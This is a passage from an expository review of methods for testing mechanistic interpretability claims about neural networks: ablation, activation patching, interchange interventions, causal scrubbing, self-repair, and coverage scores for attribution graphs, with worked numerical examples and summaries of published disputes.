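A description can predict exactly when a unit is active without showing whether the network uses that unit. To find out, researchers change the activation of the unit, or of a larger part of the network, and see how the output changes. Ablation, activation patching, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing all do this, but they support different claims. Each can also produce the result a map predicts even if the map is wrong.

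### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a part, a researcher runs the network on some prompts, runs it again with the part's activation set to zero, and compares the outputs. If the output gets worse, the network needed the part on those prompts. Setting the activation to zero can itself disrupt the network, because some parts' activations are never close to zero when it runs normally. Many researchers therefore replace the activation with the part's average, or with its activation on another input chosen at random.

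Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state with a state saved from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a model that completes sentences about where landmarks are. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one part, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites that part's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the inserted state was sufficient to change the answer.

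Sufficiency and necessity need separate tests. Suppose a clean prompt contains the information the task requires and a corrupted prompt lacks it. Copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer. Copying the corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the model can still answer correctly without the information in that state. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions.

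Researchers often report the result as a recovery score,

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. A standard test sentence mentions that Mary and John went to a shop, and then stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The small language model GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". Here g is the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" against "John". It averages about 3.5 on such sentences, or odds of 33 to 1. If corrupting the prompt lowers it to 0.5 and a patch raises it to 2.6, the recovery is 0.7.

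A high recovery is evidence of mediation, meaning that the input's effect on the output can pass through the patched part. This is more informative when the part is small. Copying the whole residual stream at every position gives a recovery of 1 in any transformer, because everything later is computed from it. Even for a single head, we can't tell from recovery what the state contains.

### Interchange interventions and a worked example

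An interchange intervention is a patch with a prediction attached. The researcher proposes an algorithm, matches one of its variables to a state in the network, and makes the same replacement in both. The input that the network is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the new state is the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of N such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

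IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ],

where yᵢ is the network's output after the replacement, ŷᵢ is the algorithm's, and 1[·] equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a map claims that a certain state stores a + b. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. We then replace this state with its value from the source input (4, 5, 6). If the map is right, the state now holds 9, and the network adds the base's c, 3, to output 12. But an output of 12 would also fit a rival map in which the state stores b + c, because the state would then hold 11 and the network would add the base's a, 1.

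| What the state stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Changing one number in the source can make the two maps predict different outputs. With base (a, b, c) and source (a′, b′, c′), the a + b map predicts a′ + b′ + c and the b + c map predicts a + b′ + c′. These predictions are equal exactly when a′ − a = c′ − c. If we draw all the numbers at random from 0 to 9, that happens in 6.7% of tests. So if the network stores a + b, the b + c map will have an IIA of 6.7%. But if every source differs from its base only in b, both maps will score 100%, however many tests we run.

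High IIA supports a stronger claim than high recovery, because the algorithm has to predict the particular answer. An output of 12 with source (4, 5, 7) also shows no effect of the base's a and b, which is evidence that they affect the output only through the state. Even an IIA of 100% supports the algorithm only for the interventions tested.

The replaced state can be a direction in the network's activation space, or a subspace of several directions, rather than a single unit. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace whose replacement gives the predicted outputs. Researchers have to limit how flexible this alignment can be, because an unrestricted alignment can match any network to any algorithm. They also have to measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs of inputs that the search didn't use.

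### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test whether the information a map treats as irrelevant really is irrelevant. If a state stores only a + b, we should be able to run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), replace that state with the one from (2, 1, 9), where a + b is also 3, and still get 6. If the state stores b + c instead, as on the rival map, the replacement holds 10 and the network will output 11.

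Scrubbing simultaneously makes all the replacements that the map allows. The a + b state comes from one input with the right sum, the state that carries c comes from another input with the right c, and the activation of any part that the map leaves out comes from a random input. The researcher repeats this over many inputs and compares the network's average performance with its normal performance. A large drop means that the map omitted something important.

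A vague map can pass this test easily. If a map claims only that the state depends on a and b in some way, the test only allows replacement states from inputs with the same a and b, and these will hardly change anything. Interchange interventions are harder for such a map to pass because it must predict a new output, so the two tests are most useful together. Neither test can distinguish a state that stores the sum from one that stores a and b separately for later parts of the network to add, since the outputs would be identical. A probe that tries to read a from the state could distinguish them.

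### Backup parts and misleading averages

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit difference, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. Later components have made up the other 1.5, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found in experiments on factual recall that ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on text from the full range of the training data and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes.

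Some self-repair is a side effect of the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head's contribution can make the residual stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda trace another part of self-repair to small sets of neurons.

To detect self-repair, a researcher can measure the head's direct contribution to the output in a normal run and compare it with the total change in output after ablation. If the change is much smaller, the researcher can find which later parts changed their activations and ablate them along with the head. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether to credit the behaviour to the original layer or to the parts that compensate for it. A map can include both if it marks which part produces the behaviour in a normal run.

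Self-repair also makes averages hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied widely between prompts and sometimes overcorrected, restoring more than the head had contributed. If an ablation lowers the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and raises it by 2 on the rest, its average effect is zero. A researcher who reports only the average will conclude that the part does nothing, but a plot of the effect on each prompt would show two groups.

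### States the network never normally reaches

Copying part of one state into another can create a combination that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case in which each state is a pair of numbers and all the normal states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the circle's right edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In trained models, they found unusual states after DAS interventions, after replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and after mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of state. Causal scrubbing has a milder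 version of the problem, since it inserts only activations that the network produces, though the network may never produce them together.

Many of these unusual states are harmless because their unusual features don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which such a state is harmful. Four numbers feed three units, and the network outputs "class A" if the units' total is positive. Two class-B states each give a total of zero. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network classify both as class A, as predicted. But for one of them, the whole total comes from a unit that is inactive on every normal state of either class, so the patch works through a mechanism the network doesn't use on normal states.

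In an extended version of the network, that unit also makes a third class easier to trigger in certain contexts. A patch that looks safe in the tested contexts could therefore change the network's behaviour in others.

One precaution is to measure how far a patched state is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags states more than 2 units from the average. It then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in scores, and pernicious otherwise. This rule can mislabel a patch that works through the right mechanism, because such a patch should also have a large effect. Distance also grows with the number of dimensions, so without a correction, an ordinary state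 of 768 numbers would typically be about 28 units from the average.

### The dispute over subspace patching

The best-known argument about unusual states concerns patches along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the projections of two states onto it, patching from A into B gives

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

Makelov and colleagues argued that such a patch can work even if the network never uses v. The direction might combine a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. The difference along the disconnected part then causes the patch to activate the dormant part, which changes the output.

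Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so normally only the third unit carries the signal to the output. If x is 1 and we patch in the state for an input of 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if it stored its input in the first two units, which play no part in the normal calculation.

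They then used DAS on GPT-2 Small to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in the Mary and John sentences. Each patch was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A share above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

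| Patch in layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed a component that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after they had replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the disconnected part made little difference. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so they used the part that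 the three attention heads most responsible for copying the name do not read.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their main objection is that a correct direction can fail the same test. In the copying network, the third unit carries the signal, and patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives 5. If we remove the disconnected part of that direction, which has no effect on the output, the patched network gives only 1.8. They argue that normal activations generally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation can also have a disconnected part.

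Wu and colleagues also dispute the choice of metric. They take a change in 4.2% of answers to mean that the search found nothing, and they report an IIA of around 85% in their own work on a larger model. The logit difference can shrink a lot without any change in behaviour. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, about half of the logit difference is gone, but the model still picks the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their metric by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer. A part that reliably removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone, and three such parts together would change it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the simplest remedy is to report both numbers so that readers can see whether a conclusion holds for only one of them.

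Wu and colleagues' counterexample shows that a direction is not necessarily spurious just because its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. The result with random weights is harder to answer, because if the search can find an effective direction in an MLP that has learned nothing, finding one in the trained MLP is poor evidence that the MLP learned to carry the position of the names. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' search reached an IIA of 70%. Part of the remaining disagreement depends on the claim being made. A dormant pathway is compatible with the claim that a direction can control the output, but it undermines the claim that the network ordinarily uses that direction.

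### A test with planted pathways

Neither group could check its interpretation against a known answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but an unusual internal state can activate them. Turning the pathways off shows which successful interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on tasks where the models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she".

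When distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained on a model with easily visible planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the subspace that carries the real signal. It still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in such a model is therefore weak evidence of how the model works without intervention. The problem was smaller for "is" and "are" in GPT-2 Small, where the pathways accounted for at most about 7% of DAS's successes when it was unrestricted.

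On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from normal states were worse than guessing at detecting which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway (AUROCs of 0.21–0.46). The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision. Mahalanobis distance did better in some models and worse in others.

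Their own detector uses later layers instead. It reruns the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This worked well (AUROC 0.82–1.00) when the pathway pushed single neurons out of their normal range. It usually failed when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. On the three larger models, the AUROC for those pathways was 0.39–0.70, and a more elaborate version helped only in some cases.

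In the models without planted pathways, the detector found that at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded in 2,232 cases when it was barred from only one main component of the state and the direction that unrestricted DAS had found. None of these successes relied on such neurons. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that real signals spread over many directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 restricted successes on the "is" or "are" task seemed to depend on abnormal activity.

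Makelov and colleagues were right that a search will exploit a hidden pathway that is available and easy to use. There is little sign so far that ordinary interventions do this in unmodified models, but the evidence has a large gap because the measurement misses most cases in which each neuron stays within its normal range. In models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of those cases, compared with 80–94% of the visible ones.

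### Matching claims to the evidence

Several proposals from 2026 would require researchers to state more precisely what an intervention has shown. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. For example, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable at that layer, which is a claim about association. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there affects refusal on the tested prompts, but not that they have found "the refusal mechanism". A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

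We can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one state changed, whereas we can't observe what would have happened to a patient without a drug they have already taken. Joshi and colleagues point out that we still have to specify what stays fixed in the rerun. In the earlier self-repair example, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 if later parts can respond, and by 2 if we hold them at their original values. Both numbers are correct, but the first includes the later parts' compensation and the second excludes it. A paper that reports how "necessary" the head is should specify which effect it means.

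An experiment's conclusion also rests on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to identify the claimed cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the chosen parts account for every route to the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu want a paper's abstract to state whether its claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. They want the main text to number the assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. For the addition map, one assumption would be that the sources don't always change a and c by the same amount. If they did, the b + c map could pass the same test.

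Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. They report the same for an audit of 30 more, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which cannot show whether a paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. A more serious worry is that authors will paste in standard wording, and Lin and Liu accept that reviewers would have to tell real assumptions from a checklist.

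Even a well-chosen measurement comes from a limited number of tests. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA, recovery and similar scores as averages over a stated population of inputs and interventions, and puts bounds on them. If each score lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average is within

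√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. For 2,000 tests this is about 0.03. Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when these seem convincing, which makes the simple bound invalid. A version that allows constant checking widens it to about 0.07. Asiaee also uses a method that takes advantage of low variation in the scores, and it narrows the bound to about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 Small. With that method, a circuit of 13 attention heads needed 357 tests to establish an average recovery of at least 0.95, and one of 7 heads needed 1,545. A researcher who picks the best of many circuits needs a further correction.

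The bounds apply only to the stated interventions and score. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each kept unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value on another image, the two networks gave the same answer 99% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. In a separate comparison at 50%, fidelity was 0.67 when measured by matching answers and 0.58 when measured by the full output probabilities, a gap too large to be chance.

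Restricting scores to between 0 and 1 can also hide opposite effects. Asiaee's recovery score sets negative values to 0. If a patch has a recovery of 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, the true average is 0, but the reported average is 0.5. Running more tests would not correct this error.

Asiaee states that the bounds concern estimation, not whether an explanation has found the right causal structure. For example, suppose a researcher runs 1,000 tests on the addition network, using sources that differ from their bases only in b. If the network passes them all, the simple bound puts the IIA of the a + b map above 95%, but it also gives the same lower bound for the b + c map.

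## Measuring how much of the computation the map leaves out

A map can contain only correct labels and tested causal claims and still leave out most of what the network does. The tests described so far each check a single description or proposed variable. To find out what a whole map omits, researchers substitute it for the part of the network it describes and measure what changes.

### Four measures of coverage

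The simplest measure is reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the network's real activations and the map's version of them. Researchers usually divide it by the variance of the activations. The explained variance used earlier to score SAEs is 1 minus this ratio, so a ratio of 0.1 means that the map explains 90% of the variance. Both measures give most weight to whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses it. For example, a state might consist of two numbers, one with a variance of 99 and no effect on the output, and one with a variance of 1 that determines the output. A map that reproduces only the first number explains 99% of the variance but omits everything that affects the output.

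Loss recovered measures the map's effect on the network's predictions. It extends the replacement test from a single unit to the whole map, and gives the share of the increase in loss from ablation that inserting the map avoids. Suppose a model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.3 with the map inserted, and rises to 10.0 with the mapped activations set to zero. The map recovers 6.7 of the 7.0 points, or about 96%. If we instead replace the activations with their averages, the ablated loss might be only 5.0, and the same map would recover 1.7 of 2.0 points, or 85%. A score of 96% therefore means little unless we know the baseline. In a reply to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the researcher Leo Gao warned that setting activations to zero makes the score misleadingly high.

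Circuit completeness applies to one behaviour at a time. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In the test sentences described earlier, GPT-2 Small's logit for "Mary" is about 3.5 higher than its logit for "John". If a proposed circuit gives a difference of 3.2 by itself, it accounts for 91% of the full model's difference.

This score can miss backup parts. To look for them, the researcher can remove the same attention head from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit drops to 0.5 and the full model only to 2.5, the model has another route that the circuit lacks. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, also found that such scores can change a lot with seemingly minor changes to the ablation.

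### What a small rise in loss can hide

Prediction loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the map raises the loss by 0.3 on every token, each correct token becomes about 26% less likely, since e^−0.3 is about 0.74. But the rise may be uneven. Suppose the map omits an ability that only one token in a thousand requires, such as carrying a digit in long addition. On those tokens, the probability of the correct token might fall from 90% to 0.6%, which adds 5 to their loss but only 0.005 to the average. An average rise of 0.3 could come from sixty omissions of that size.

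Another way to judge the gap is by how much less training would have produced the same loss. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of 2024 into a language model's residual stream usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits of SAE features requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

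The same gap in loss is equivalent to a larger cut in training compute when the original model is better. On a hypothetical scaling curve, the loss is 1.7 plus a term proportional to C^−0.15, where C is the training compute. Going from 3.0 to 3.3 is equivalent to cutting the compute by a factor of 4, while going from 2.0 to 2.3 is equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 100. With an ablated loss of 10.0, the loss recovered is about 96% in both cases.

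Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model, and that he usually reports the change in loss. The comparison also doesn't show which abilities the model has lost, because a model with a faulty part may fail in different places from a model with less training. It seems best to publish all three losses and break down the rise by type of text and by task. When pruning neurons, inneratom-ai allowed a 2.9% rise, a figure taken from the Goodfire result. This is also an average and needs the same breakdown.

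### Building a replacement model

Anthropic's attribution graphs are a good test of these measures because Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs' coverage in several ways. Each graph describes a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

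The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

The replacement model built from the transcoder with 11.5% error matched the original's top prediction only about half the time. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but once it replaces every MLP, each layer receives a slightly wrong input from the layers before it, and the errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues also tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" ones, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

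The local replacement model adds correction terms to match the original model on a single prompt, and it keeps the rescaling factors at their original values. Each correction term is the difference between a real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it, and appears in the graph as an error node. An error node affects other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past it.

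The corrections are fixed, so the match may fail when a researcher changes something in the model. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.2, so the correction is 0.8. After a researcher alters an earlier feature, the real MLP might give 6.0 and the transcoder 4.5. The local replacement model still adds the old correction of 0.8, so it gives 5.3 instead of 6.0.

### Scoring an attribution graph

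Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's explanation depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score counts only paths to the output that start at input tokens, not error nodes.

The completeness and replacement scores can differ greatly. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error nodes, completeness is 80%. If every path from the tokens to the output also has five links, the replacement score is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

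On one prompt, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. One reason for the difference is that cross-layer graphs have shorter paths, so there are fewer points where errors can enter. In another comparison, the average path length was 2.3 for cross-layer graphs and 3.7 for per-layer graphs.

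But shorter paths aren't necessarily the paths the model uses. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer graph replaces them all with features in layer 1, and it doesn't show a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model goes through that stage, the cross-layer graph is less faithful there, despite its better score.

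Pruning lowers completeness further. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default version with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The paper's simplified diagrams show even fewer nodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. These omissions make the diagrams easier to read, but they also mean that a pruned graph's score does not apply to the diagram drawn from it.

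### Testing the mechanism with perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "36+59=", which it normally answers with 95. In their graph of this computation, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features changed the answer to 98, which keeps the approximate size and has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support separate paths for last digit and size, but they don't support a precise account of what happens when one input is missing.

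Larger tests gave similarly mixed results. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Another test compared the effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from direction, because at a similarity of 0.8 even an effect of the best possible length would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

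The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these later effects and clearly worse at predicting their size, so lower reconstruction error did not make the mechanism more faithful.

In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues used an easier standard. They usually changed several features together, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and reported the layer range with the largest effect. They acknowledge that the graphs' predictions are much more detailed than these experiments can test.

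### Omissions that the scores don't count

Error nodes at least show where something is missing. In one example, a user asks Ameisen and colleagues' model for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspelt words, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request. The transcoder was probably trained on little text like it. A good average score on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to coverage of unusual prompts, which often matter most for safety.

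Other omissions don't appear as error nodes. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature that is active on the correct option. The important step is determining that 1945 is correct, and much of that computation seems to happen in the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. A graph can leave out this step and still have a completeness score near 1, because the score covers only the nodes in the graph.

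Inactive features can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that become inactive when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, a researcher has to find out why those features stayed inactive, but the graph normally includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin". This method works only if the researcher already has an idea of what to compare.

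In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers said that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The researchers were judging their own method, but the figure is useful because published case studies come mainly from the successes.

An MLP's neurons together reproduce its output exactly, so a graph built from them leaves out none of the MLP's computation until researchers prune it. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues pruned neurons whose activations were below a threshold, and found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate which neurons matter, and their results for neurons were much better. The results may differ partly because a neuron with a small activation can have a large effect. A graph of MLP neurons still needs a separate account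 of the attention patterns, because attention heads compute those.

### Testing each step and the steps combined

Small errors at each layer can add up to a large error by the end, so a map with several steps needs two kinds of test, one for each step alone and one for the steps combined. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) formalises these tests as four axioms. It treats the network as a sequence of components and the map as a simpler program with the same number of steps. An abstraction function, α, translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, much as a probe does. A concretisation function, γ, translates symbols back into activations.

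| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The map's steps from the input through step i | The network's state after step i, translated by α |
| 2. Component equivalence | The map's step i alone, starting from the network's translated state | The network's state after step i, translated by α |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The map's steps through step i, then γ, then the rest of the network | The network's normal output |
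| 4. Component replaceability | The map's step i alone, starting from the network's translated state, then γ, then the rest of the network | The network's normal output |

Each match must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Axioms 2 and 4 test each step separately, while Axioms 1 and 3 test all the steps so far together. Suppose a map has ten steps, and each fails on a different 5% of inputs. Every step satisfies Axiom 2 with ε = 0.05, but the combined steps may be wrong on half the inputs, or on all of them if the map has twenty such steps.

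Axioms 1 and 2 compare internal states, while 3 and 4 compare outputs. Palumbo and colleagues argue that interchange interventions and causal scrubbing are incomplete because they judge a map by the network's output without directly checking that each intermediate state matches. They also point out that Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a network that learned modular addition provided evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but not 1 and 3. It therefore didn't test whether errors build up from one step to the next.

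### A network that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "not x₁ or x₂", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Setting x₀ to true and x₁ to false makes both of these clauses true. Their problems had ten clauses and up to five variables. They generated a million problems with a solution and a million without, and used 60% of them for training. The trained network answered 99.76% of the test problems correctly.

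According to their map, the network's first block groups the text into clauses, and the second block checks the clauses against possible assignments of true and false to the variables. A small network can do this because five variables have only 32 assignments. They worked out the first block from its attention patterns. The second block needed more than that, so they learned what its units compute by fitting decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions.

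Agreement between outputs is weak evidence for this map. Any program that solves 2-SAT correctly, including one that never tries assignments, will agree with the network on about 99.76% of problems. The standard fast method follows chains of implications, such as "if x₁ is true, then x₂ must be true". If the network used that method, its answers would be almost the same, but its internal states would not record which assignments satisfy the clauses. Axioms 1 and 2 can distinguish the two accounts if α only reads what is in the activations. A powerful α could compute the satisfying assignments itself, and the map would then pass even if the network had never computed them.

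To measure each ε, Palumbo and colleagues count how many of the 80,000 problems set aside for testing the map violate the axiom, then calculate a confidence interval. If 800 of these violated an axiom, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.93% to 1.07%. The error rate should also be compared with that of a map that always answers "yes". Half the problems have a solution, so such a map would match the network's output about half the time.

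Palumbo and colleagues present evidence that their maps of this network and the modular addition network satisfy the axioms, which they describe as a minimum that may not always be sufficient. The axioms require exact matches, so the map has to use discrete symbols and the network's output has to be a definite answer rather than a list of probabilities. The axioms therefore cannot detect a change in the network's confidence that leaves its answer the same. Applying them to a language model would also take much more work, because nobody has a short program for the whole computation.

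### Hilton's objection to neuron labels

In October 2026, many readers took Cammarata's essay to mean that researchers could now understand language models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies mathematical ways to explain neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report by MIT Technology Review, Hilton added that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, and Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture.

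Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main function is compatible with Hilton's figure of 0.01%, because the two percentages measure different things. Suppose a model has a million neurons, each of which reads 5,000 numbers from the residual stream and writes 5,000 back. Its MLPs then have 10 billion weights, and a 20-word label for every neuron comes to 20 million words. The labels describe when neurons are active, but they leave out most of how the neurons combine and everything the attention heads do. Comparing the number of words with the number of weights doesn't measure understanding either, because a short explanation can cover many weights. There is no agreed unit of understanding, so 0.01% is best read as a judgement that very little is known.

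Cammarata can reply that labels make the remaining work easier. If a network's own neurons are legible, researchers can study how they connect without first training a second model that reconstructs the network imperfectly. Cammarata's main evidence comes from image models. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Shone and Dunlap's earlier finding that the neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts gives some support for looking beyond single neurons. But Cammarata also told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, that the work is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

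Researchers also disagree about how complete a map needs to be. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific problems. A partial map may be enough to solve such problems.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) sets a much higher standard. Winer, who works at ARC but speaks only for himself, hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if no test has ever produced such a failure. If a model fails on one prompt in ten million, a test of a million prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the failures barely affect the average loss. A map could therefore recover nearly all of the loss and still omit the mechanism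 that causes the failures.

An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by simulating individual neurons. Researchers could simulate ten neurons at once, then a thousand, then a whole layer, and report the loss and the results on specific tasks each time. If the damage grew much faster than the number of simulated neurons, that would support Hilton's view that the labels leave out most of what matters. If the damage stayed small, the labels would capture more of the computation than Hilton thinks, at least on the texts and tasks tested.

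## Asking whether a rival map passes the same tests

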